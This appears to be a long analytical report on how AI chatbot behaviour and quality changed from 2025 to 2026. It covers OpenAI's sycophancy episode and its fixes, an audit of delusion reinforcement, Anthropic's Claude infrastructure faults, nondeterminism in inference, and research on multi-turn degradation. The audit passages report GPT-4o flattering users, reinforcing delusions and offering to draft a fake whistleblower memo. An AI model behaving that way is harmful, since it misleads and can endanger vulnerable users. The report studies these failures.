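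OpenAI weighed favourable numbers against the testers' unease and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision, and Willison considered it the biggest mistake of the episode. The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because "slightly off" is a vague reason to hold back an update. OpenAI did not say how often testers had made similar remarks about updates that turned out well. A specific test for sycophancy would have provided evidence to support their impression.

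The company promised to add such tests, to let behavioural problems block a release and to try some updates on volunteers first. In June 2025 it withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. That suggests its monitoring could catch some problems soon after release, although flattery is harder to count than flagged content.

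### The correction in GPT-5

Restoring the old version of GPT-4o removed the April change but left the earlier sycophancy in place. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. The traffic figures are more convincing, because a model trained on a sycophancy score should do well on a similar offline test.

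Some users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal. OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through the system prompt, and in February it made the model's answers more measured.

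### An audit through the chat window

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) independently tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT website. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, a trusting person who could be led into delusional thinking. The conversations began from 14 opening messages, of which five suggested mania or psychosis, five were about conspiracies and four were about other subjects, such as whether an AI is conscious.

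Testing two models through two interfaces produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each, or 1,120 answers. For the website tests, research assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT, using temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect later ones. Two research assistants and a GPT-5 grader then marked each answer for four harmful behaviours and four protective ones. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one answer could contain several instances.

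The table gives the average total strength per turn, according to the human graders.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All protective | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
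| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

On the website, GPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was less than a third of GPT-4o's, and its score for sycophancy was about half. Both differences are large compared with the statistical uncertainty, but the increase in protective behaviour, from 2.39 to 3.22, is not.

GPT-4o referred users to outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often later, whereas GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake company denial.

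Kirgis and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. This is somewhat too high, because their figure of 0.78 per turn adds up the strengths of the behaviours instead of counting them. Even if every instance were mild, there would be fewer than four in five turns. The graders also disagreed a good deal about what counted as sycophancy, and their turn-by-turn scores correlated at only 0.21. Their agreement on harmful and protective behaviour overall was better, at 0.52.

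GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was 1.7 times as strong through the API as on the website, and referrals to help almost disappeared. GPT-5's was stronger on the website, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. OpenAI had described the two API names, chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, as giving access to the models in ChatGPT.

Different system prompts, filters or the router could explain the gap. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, and from October 3, 2025 it sent them to GPT-5 Instant when a user had selected a non-reasoning model. Some of the website answers attributed to GPT-4o may therefore have come from a different model. One research assistant wrote that a GPT-4o conversation on the website "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". If this happened often, the audit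 understates the difference between the two models, though it still describes what a user who selected GPT-4o would have received.

### The reversal between August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October with results from mid-August. The August results came from their co-author Samuel Paech, who created Spiral-Bench, the test they based the audit on. In August, harmful behaviour under the name gpt-5-chat-latest was about ten times as strong as protective behaviour. In October, protective behaviour was stronger, by a similar order of magnitude according to the GPT-5 grader and by a factor of 2.6 according to the human graders. The project page for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* lists this as evidence that model behaviour "changes silently over time".

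A difference between the two test set-ups could have produced the same result. Both used Kimi K2 to play the user and GPT-5 as the grader, and the comparison covers only the 14 opening messages they shared. However, the software Paech describes in *Spiral-Bench* splits a conversation into chunks for grading, while the audit graded each answer as it arrived. Paech's software can also insert extra text into the prompts. The audit reached the models through a reseller, OpenRouter, which Paech may or may not have used.

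GPT-4o went through both procedures and its scores stayed roughly the same, whereas a change in grading or in the simulated user would probably have affected both models. Another possible explanation is a mix-up of names. The Decoder reported that "GPT-5" was among the safest models in Spiral-Bench's original results, with more than 86 points, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold excess of harmful behaviour. That score probably belongs to OpenAI's separate reasoning model, also called GPT-5, rather than to the chat model in the audit.

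OpenAI had also announced an update that would explain the reversal. On October 3 it began rolling out a version of GPT-5 Instant trained to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to help. The alias gpt-5-chat-latest should have moved to the new version along with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the versions of August 15 and October 3. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent on difficult conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent on emotional reliance. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the improvement is in the same kind of behaviour the audit measured.

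The October update is therefore the most likely cause, though some doubt remains because Kirgis and colleagues do not give the exact dates of their October tests, and the rollout may have taken time. "Silent" is the wrong word for the update because it was public, although their timeline of ChatGPT's year omits it. They also argue that such changes make safety testing practically useless, because a company may deploy something different the next day. That is a fair worry about any alias, but in this case the model had become safer, so anyone relying on the August result would have overestimated the danger.

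### Sycophancy scores in 2026

Later measurements show no return to the behaviour of April 2025, but no steady progress either. In the broadest comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning. Another model counted the arguments for and against the user's preference. All 102 models gave more arguments for it than against, and there was no significant trend after 2024. The researchers changed the counting model for systems added after April 2026, which could hide a small trend but probably not a large one.

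They also tested whether people want more sycophancy, in an experiment with 1,500 participants. Those who used a chatbot designed to be more sycophantic rated it slightly less useful than the standard one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. This suggests that users do not always reward extra flattery, which complicates the explanation of the April 2025 update. However, the participants were making decisions set by the experiment, such as investments and donations, and people may judge a chatbot differently when they confide in it.

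Successive versions from a single company can also get worse and then recover. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, where higher means more sycophantic. The increase was statistically clear but small, and Gemini 3.0 did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit found a small improvement between two of its models. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10 (lower is better), over about 4,000 automated investigations each.

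Results on delusions are less encouraging. *DelusionEval* (2026) used real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Newer models were not reliably better, and every model family often responded in ways linked to promoting delusions. These histories are probably a harder test than the 20-turn conversations in the Princeton-led audit, since the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent when 350 earlier messages were added.

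OpenAI's reporting has moved away from sycophancy. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, lists no separate sycophancy test, though the company may still run one internally. It reports results from simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. On self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 85.2 per cent in the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 96.7 per cent in June, then fell to 90.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the fall statistically significant but released the model after tests with live users showed no increase in undesirable responses. In April 2025 it had also released a model after a favourable live test, despite conflicting evidence, but that test mainly measured whether users liked the answers.

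## Claude's quality declines of 2025 and 2026

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's weights, but Anthropic attributed two later declines in Claude's quality to faults and settings outside the weights. In August and September 2025, the problems were in the software that runs the model. In March and April 2026, they were in Claude Code, a program in which Claude reads, edits and runs a programmer's code. Users complained in both cases before Anthropic knew what was wrong.

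| Problem | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 (fix complete on Anthropic's own platforms by September 16) | 30 to 42 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | 8 |
| Most probable word dropped | August 25 or 26 to September 4 or 12, 2025, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | 34 |
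| Earlier reasoning deleted | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | 15 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | 4 |

### Requests on the wrong servers

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was preparing a version of its Sonnet 4 model with a context window of a million tokens (word fragments), and had set up separate servers for it. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error began sending some short requests to those servers on August 5, at first affecting about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, unintentionally caused many more short requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long texts gave worse answers to short requests.

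The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. The overall percentages therefore understate the effect on some users. Suppose Claude normally fails at one task in ten, but at half of them on a wrong server. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10 to 10.3 per cent, which would be hard to notice. If 16 per cent are misrouted, it rises to 16.4 per cent. But a programmer whose session is stuck on a wrong server sees half of her tasks fail, while a colleague using the same model sees nothing unusual.

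About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The problem affected few customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

On August 25 Anthropic introduced a second problem, a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to word fragments that did not fit the text, so some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programmers got obvious syntax errors in their code. The problem affected two of the larger Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

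### How the most probable word disappeared

The third fault was in the sampling step, which picks the next word fragment at random according to the model's probabilities. Drawing from the whole vocabulary would occasionally produce nonsense, so the software first discards the unlikely candidates. Top-k selection keeps the *k* most probable candidates, while top-p selection adds candidates in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic.

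Take the sentence "The capital of France is", with invented probabilities, whole words instead of fragments and *k* set to 3.

| Next word | Model's probability | Chance after correct selection | Chance if the top word is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 92.8% | 0 |
| the | 4% | 4.1% | 44.4% |
| located | 3% | 3.1% | 33.3% |
| a | 2% | 0 | 22.2% |
| All others | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The model's probabilities are the same in both cases. "Paris" still has by far the highest probability, but the software can no longer select it.

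Finding the most probable next words exactly is slow, because Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more and has to sort probabilities spread across them. The company therefore used a faster, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely words. In late August 2025, a fault in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, caused this method to sometimes return completely wrong results, including lists without the most probable word.

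A repair to an earlier problem had hidden the fault for some time. The earlier problem came from numerical precision, the number of digits a computer keeps. A computer that keeps three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 to get 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Claude's software calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps between two and three significant digits, but the compiler converted some steps to a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven. Words with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 are tied in the 16-bit format, but the first is higher in the 32-bit format. Parts of the program that should have ranked the same word as most probable could therefore rank different ones first, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped altogether.

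Anthropic discovered this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method.

The new fault was very hard to diagnose because it appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and reversed the change there on September 4. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, so the company reversed the change in that model on September 12. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, and later switched to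 exact selection, which is slightly slower.

Anthropic's usual checks missed all three problems. The company ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and released changes to a small group first. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which partly explains why the benchmarks missed the decline. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not reported them. The reports were contradictory because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

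### Variation between identical requests

The early complaints were also hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in the model's answers. Most of this variation arises because the software picks each token by a random draw. A tester can switch off the draw by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Identical requests should then produce identical answers, but they often do not.

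*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of the open-weight Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

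The differences start with rounding. A computer rounds after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time, although engineers often blame the differences on parallel processing, in which many processor cores finish in an unpredictable order.

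They traced the variation to batch size instead. A server handles several people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software divides long sums among the cores, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost tied, and everything after that word may differ. One person's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though nothing from other people's requests leaks into it.

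When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26, so providers have a reason not to use it.

Other causes probably contribute. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, examined how outputs diverge across hardware, software and precision settings, which is relevant to Claude because Anthropic runs it on three families of chips. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API and to a small Llama model on a local machine. At temperature 0, the number of distinct answers was 24 per cent of the number of runs for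 GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for the Llama model, or roughly seven and three distinct answers in 30 runs. A perfectly consistent model would give one. The local model processed one request at a time, so batch size cannot explain its variation. The study is small, and it counted even harmless changes of wording as differences.

Most such differences are harmless, as when one answer says Feynman was born in Queens and another says New York City. But they make a real decline harder to see, and give a company a plausible reason to dismiss early reports of one.

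The compiler fault also complicates Anthropic's statement, in its first postmortem, that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That may well be true as a matter of policy, but the fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch size depends on load. Claude's quality could therefore have varied with demand without anyone at Anthropic deciding that it should, and users could not have told this apart from deliberate cost-cutting.

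### Lower reasoning effort

By 2026 Claude usually reasoned in writing before it acted or answered, and Claude Code had an effort setting that influenced how long it reasoned. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

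On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, this made Claude slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. A message in the program announced the change, and users could switch back. Most kept the medium default, and many of them complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added clearer notices, then restored the high default on April 7.

Unlike the declines of 2025, this one did not come from a malfunction. Anthropic had knowingly accepted somewhat worse answers in exchange for speed, and the product got worse for users who never changed the setting. The company wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is accurate if "model" means the weights. By the distinction used in the dispute over GPT-4, the default behaviour had changed but the capability was intact.

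The announcement did not reach every user in time. In an April discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user reported having learned of the new default only after the quality of the output had "nosedived" and perhaps a day's work had been lost.

### Reasoning that Claude Code kept deleting

The second problem of 2026 was a programming error. At every turn, Claude Code resends the whole conversation to the model, normally including the model's earlier reasoning. To save money, Anthropic caches the processed form of this text and reuses it for the next request. It deletes the cached copy after a period of inactivity, so if the user then resumes the session, the whole conversation has to be processed again.

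On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to make this cheaper. Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, then carry on as normal. Because of the error, it removed the old reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared.

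For example, Claude might rename a function throughout a program but leave one file unchanged because it has worked out that another company's software depends on the old name. When the programmer returns from lunch and asks for another change, the conversation still shows which files Claude edited, but not why it skipped that one. Claude may then rename the function there too and break the other company's software. Users reported behaviour of this general kind, namely forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic also believes that the repeated deletions kept the cache from working, which would explain why some people were using up their allowances unusually fast.

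The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because few tests leave a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the error harder to find. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10.

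Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the same code. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the error and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught it in March, because the test covered a single error and the people who assembled the relevant code already knew where the error was.

### The length limit

The last problem was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a test) and at most 100 in its final answer unless the task needed more. Staff tested the instruction for several weeks, found no decline in quality, and released it with the new model on April 16.

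While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. The instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 per cent on one test, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. The company did not name the test or give its size. If a team runs enough tests, one will show a drop by chance, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be luck. Anthropic does not propose a mechanism, but a limit of 25 words between steps could plausibly remove useful intermediate results, much as GPT-4 did worse in June 2023 when it stopped writing out its working.

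After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Those measures targeted the servers, but the 2026 problems were in Claude Code and two related products and did not affect the API. This time the company promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the exact version customers get.

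### User complaints as evidence

Users were right both times that something had gone wrong, and in April 2026 they were also angry. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions, people who felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and an AMD executive who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Willison (2026) concluded from the second postmortem that the complaints were based on real problems, though the models themselves had not caused them.

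Users were less reliable about the causes. In the Hacker News discussion, a user who had analysed months of Claude Code logs accused Anthropic of secretly varying the amount of reasoning with server load and hiding the reasoning to avoid notice. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the company had hidden the reasoning only from view, to reduce delays, and that logs without visible reasoning could mislead anyone analysing them. Neither postmortem supports the accusation, but only Anthropic could check it fully.

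Cherny's explanation was incomplete too. According to the log analysis, reasoning had fallen by about 67 per cent by late February. Cherny attributed the fall to two changes: Opus 4.6 began deciding for itself how long to reason on February 9, and Anthropic lowered the default effort on March 3 (March 4 according to the postmortem). Only the first change can explain a fall in February, and the postmortem does not list it as a cause. Some of the early complaints may therefore have had a cause that Anthropic has not acknowledged, or the estimate from the logs may be wrong. Others in the discussion said that Claude rushed its work even at high effort, and Cherny asked them for reports to see whether there was a fault or only normal variance. The lower default was still in force when he wrote, so the caching error was probably still active as well.

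Two correct alarms are not enough evidence that such alarms are usually correct. Outsiders know about these cases because the company found problems and published its findings. A provider has less reason to write about an investigation that finds nothing.

OpenAI did publish one such result. In September and October 2025, users increasingly complained that Codex, its rival to Claude Code, had declined. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a dedicated team found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and an error that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The team also tested two months of prompt changes and concluded that they had done no harm.

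Part of the explanation was how people were using Codex. They had connected it to more outside tools, and a growing share of sessions ran so long that the software had to replace the conversation with a summary, and each summary lowered performance. These users could have been getting worse results even if the model itself had not declined.

Users' expectations also change after a release. In the first days, people tend to try tasks that the previous model failed, and are impressed. Later they rely on the new model for harder work and run into its limits. People rarely post that a model is working as well as it did before, so forum posts are mostly about failures. As a result, a wave of complaints can follow every release even if the provider changes nothing.

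Growing familiarity is a poor explanation for some complaints. It would not put Thai characters into English answers, or make a program forgetful only after an hour's break. It also would not make many people's experience worsen on the same day, or improve when the provider reverses a change. A report is therefore much more useful if it gives a date, a product and an example that others can repeat. Anthropic said such reports allowed it to find the faults of 2026. General complaints that a model has become stupid are a reason to run tests large enough to distinguish a difference from ordinary variation.

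### Gemini and GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026

The complaints about Google's Gemini are mostly general. Walker (2026) reported in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that, in a reader poll by the website Android Authority, more than 60 per cent of over 1,200 votes were for the view that Gemini had got worse in recent months, and just under 20 per cent were against. The voters were self-selected, and they found the poll in an article, *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (2026), in which Walker called Gemini's performance as a voice assistant "horrendous". The poll shows that many readers were dissatisfied, but it is a poor estimate of how many Gemini users were, and it is weak evidence about the model itself.

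The one established change came on October 9, when Google took its newer models away from free users and limited subscribers on the cheapest paid plan to the smaller Flash models, according to *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026). Those users got a weaker product under the same name, although Google had announced the change. It cannot explain complaints from before October or from subscribers on the more expensive plans, which it did not affect. One reader said that Gemini had last been good in December 2025, and another estimated that its answers had become about five times less comprehensive. No published test or statement from Google confirms a general decline.

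GPT-6 Astra drew complaints within days of its release in September. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), reported that users suspected OpenAI of sending their requests to weaker models, and that those writing in Chinese seemed worst affected. The headline said that OpenAI had begun to fix the problem, based on a September 15 app update that helped a little, according to some users. The article quotes no explanation from OpenAI and notes that similar complaints follow every major release.

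OpenAI models other than GPT-6 Astra have had problems that the company or people on its developer forum acknowledged. On October 27, OpenAI opened an incident notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), but the first update gave no cause. In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, users described a decline after the first few days, and a reply said that a recent fix had dealt with it, without saying what had been broken. These cases make a fault in Astra more believable, but they are not evidence of one.

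Routing to a weaker model, a shortage of computing power, or the usual disappointment after a launch would each explain the Astra complaints. The complaints seem to be concentrated among Chinese-speaking users, which counts somewhat against disappointment alone, though a Chinese outlet will also come across more Chinese complaints. For Gemini, the October restrictions probably account for some of the dissatisfaction, and users' growing familiarity with the model could account for much of the rest. Neither case has an established technical cause like those Anthropic found for Claude.

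## Forgetting in long conversations and in stored memory

When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in 2025, it found that part of the trouble came from longer sessions rather than a worse model. Other language models also tend to do worse as a conversation goes on, often long before it fills the context window. In the best-known experiment on this, models did worse when researchers spread a task over several messages than when they gave the same task in one. Assistants that save notes between conversations can also lose information or keep using outdated information.

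### One task in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in May 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues started with about 600 tasks with complete instructions, of six kinds ranging from writing Python functions to summarising about twenty documents with citations. They split each instruction into pieces, using a language model to propose the splits and checking every result by hand. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added one detail. One maths problem, for example, became five messages. The first asked how long it would be before a boy was ready for a snowball fight, and later ones gave the number of snowballs he could make in an hour, the number he wanted and the rate at which they melted.

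Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. It chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, such as one that answered a question. The model under test was not told that more details would follow. It could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt, which gave it an advantage over a model that saw the whole instruction and had only one try.

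Splitting an instruction into pieces also changes its wording, and that alone could lower the scores. To control for this, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest of the 15 models they tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
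| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, splitting the instruction lowered performance by 39 per cent on average. The bulleted list preserved 95.1 per cent of the original performance, so rewording explains little of this drop. Strong models lost about as large a share of their performance as weak ones, and the two reasoning models did no better than the rest.

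### Four imaginary pastries

One of the published conversations shows how an early guess can survive. The task was to find the total calories in a batch of pastries. Andrew had made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and the normal versions have 600 and 450 calories. The answer is therefore:

200 × (600 ÷ 3) + 300 × (450 ÷ 3) = 40,000 + 45,000 = 85,000

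In the first message, the user asked only for the total. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, could have replied with a question about what Andrew had baked. Instead, it made up four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant with 250 calories and a raspberry mille-feuille with 320. When the user mentioned the cinnamon rolls, the model added them as a fifth kind, at an invented 85 calories each. It also added the muffins as a sixth kind, at 120 calories each.

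The user then explained that a mini pastry has a third of the normal calories. The model applied this to the croissant and the mille-feuille, neither of which existed. The last two messages gave the true figures for the rolls and the muffins. The model correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but gave 45,000 as its final answer instead of adding the two.

By that point the conversation included six kinds of pastry, four of them imaginary, and the model was revising them one at a time. This probably contributed to the missing addition, but a single conversation with a small model can't prove it.

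The wider results fit the same explanation. On the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, because models may answer early on tasks that are harder for other reasons. Correct programs written over several messages were also 27 per cent longer on average than correct programs written from the complete instruction, perhaps because parts of earlier attempts stayed in them.

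### Aptitude and consistency

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it does them less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a task's scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

They illustrate this with ten tasks. With complete instructions, a model solves nine of them every time and the tenth never, so its average is 90. With split instructions its average falls to 60, which could happen in either of these ways:

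| Split instructions | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves six tasks every time and four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Solves nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, and one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were closer to the second row. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. A good run and a bad run of the same split task differed by about 50 points.

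The measure exaggerates this contrast. In four of the six kinds of task, an answer either passes or fails. A model that passes such a task in two to eight of ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, so a model that drops from ten passes to three has lost no aptitude by this definition. The finding does show that models could usually still solve the split task on a good run. In the terms of the dispute over GPT-4, the models kept most of their capability, but their behaviour became erratic.

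Making the models less random did not solve the problem. With complete instructions, Laban and colleagues cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 by lowering its temperature from 1 to 0. With split instructions, the same change cut it only from 41.0 to 31.8 and did not reduce GPT-4o-mini's at all. Responses to identical requests still differ slightly at temperature 0, and these differences accumulate over a conversation.

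The simulated conversations differ from real ones in ways that could bias the result in either direction. A real user would probably object to the imaginary croissant, whereas the simulated user rarely corrected anything. But real users also change their minds, misunderstand answers and leave out details that the simulated user always supplied by the end. The researchers believe they underestimated the problem, which is plausible for long, messy projects but less so for a short task where the user can see that an answer is wrong.

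*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models misread what a user means when the instructions are incomplete, and disputes that they have become unreliable. It proposes that a second model rewrite the user's messages as a clear, explicit instruction before the assistant sees them, which reduced the losses considerably. This account is compatible with that of Laban and colleagues, who also found that models do well when all the pieces of an instruction arrive together. The two differ mostly over whether to call the failure a fault of the model or of the interaction. In practice, that difference matters less than the finding that a warning alone has little effect. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that users might leave things out and that it could ask questions, its average over four kinds of task rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

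### How much remains in the models of 2026

Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onwards, and found that the average loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on the Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six kinds of task in September 2026. The gap between complete and split instructions, again on a scale from 0 to 100, was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Luna, the newest OpenAI model, therefore still had about 70 per cent of GPT-4o's gap on this test. The absolute figures depend heavily on the set-up, so Luna's 13.7 can't be compared directly with the 2025 results. GPT-4o's gap in the original experiment works out at about 28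 points, even though that scoring was more generous to split conversations.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) is a broader test of how models perform when a request changes. The researchers took existing tasks and wrote earlier messages that led up to them. In some conversations the user added missing details in two steps, and in others the user moved to a related task twice. The last message always completed the original task, so the researchers could score the final answer in the usual way. The table gives GPT-5.5's results in per cent.

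| Task | Complete instruction | Details added twice | Task changed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (200 problems) | 99.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 |
| Database queries (100) | 80.0 | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| Web research (100) | 65.0 | 46.0 | 62.0 |
| Repairing software (50) | 86.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

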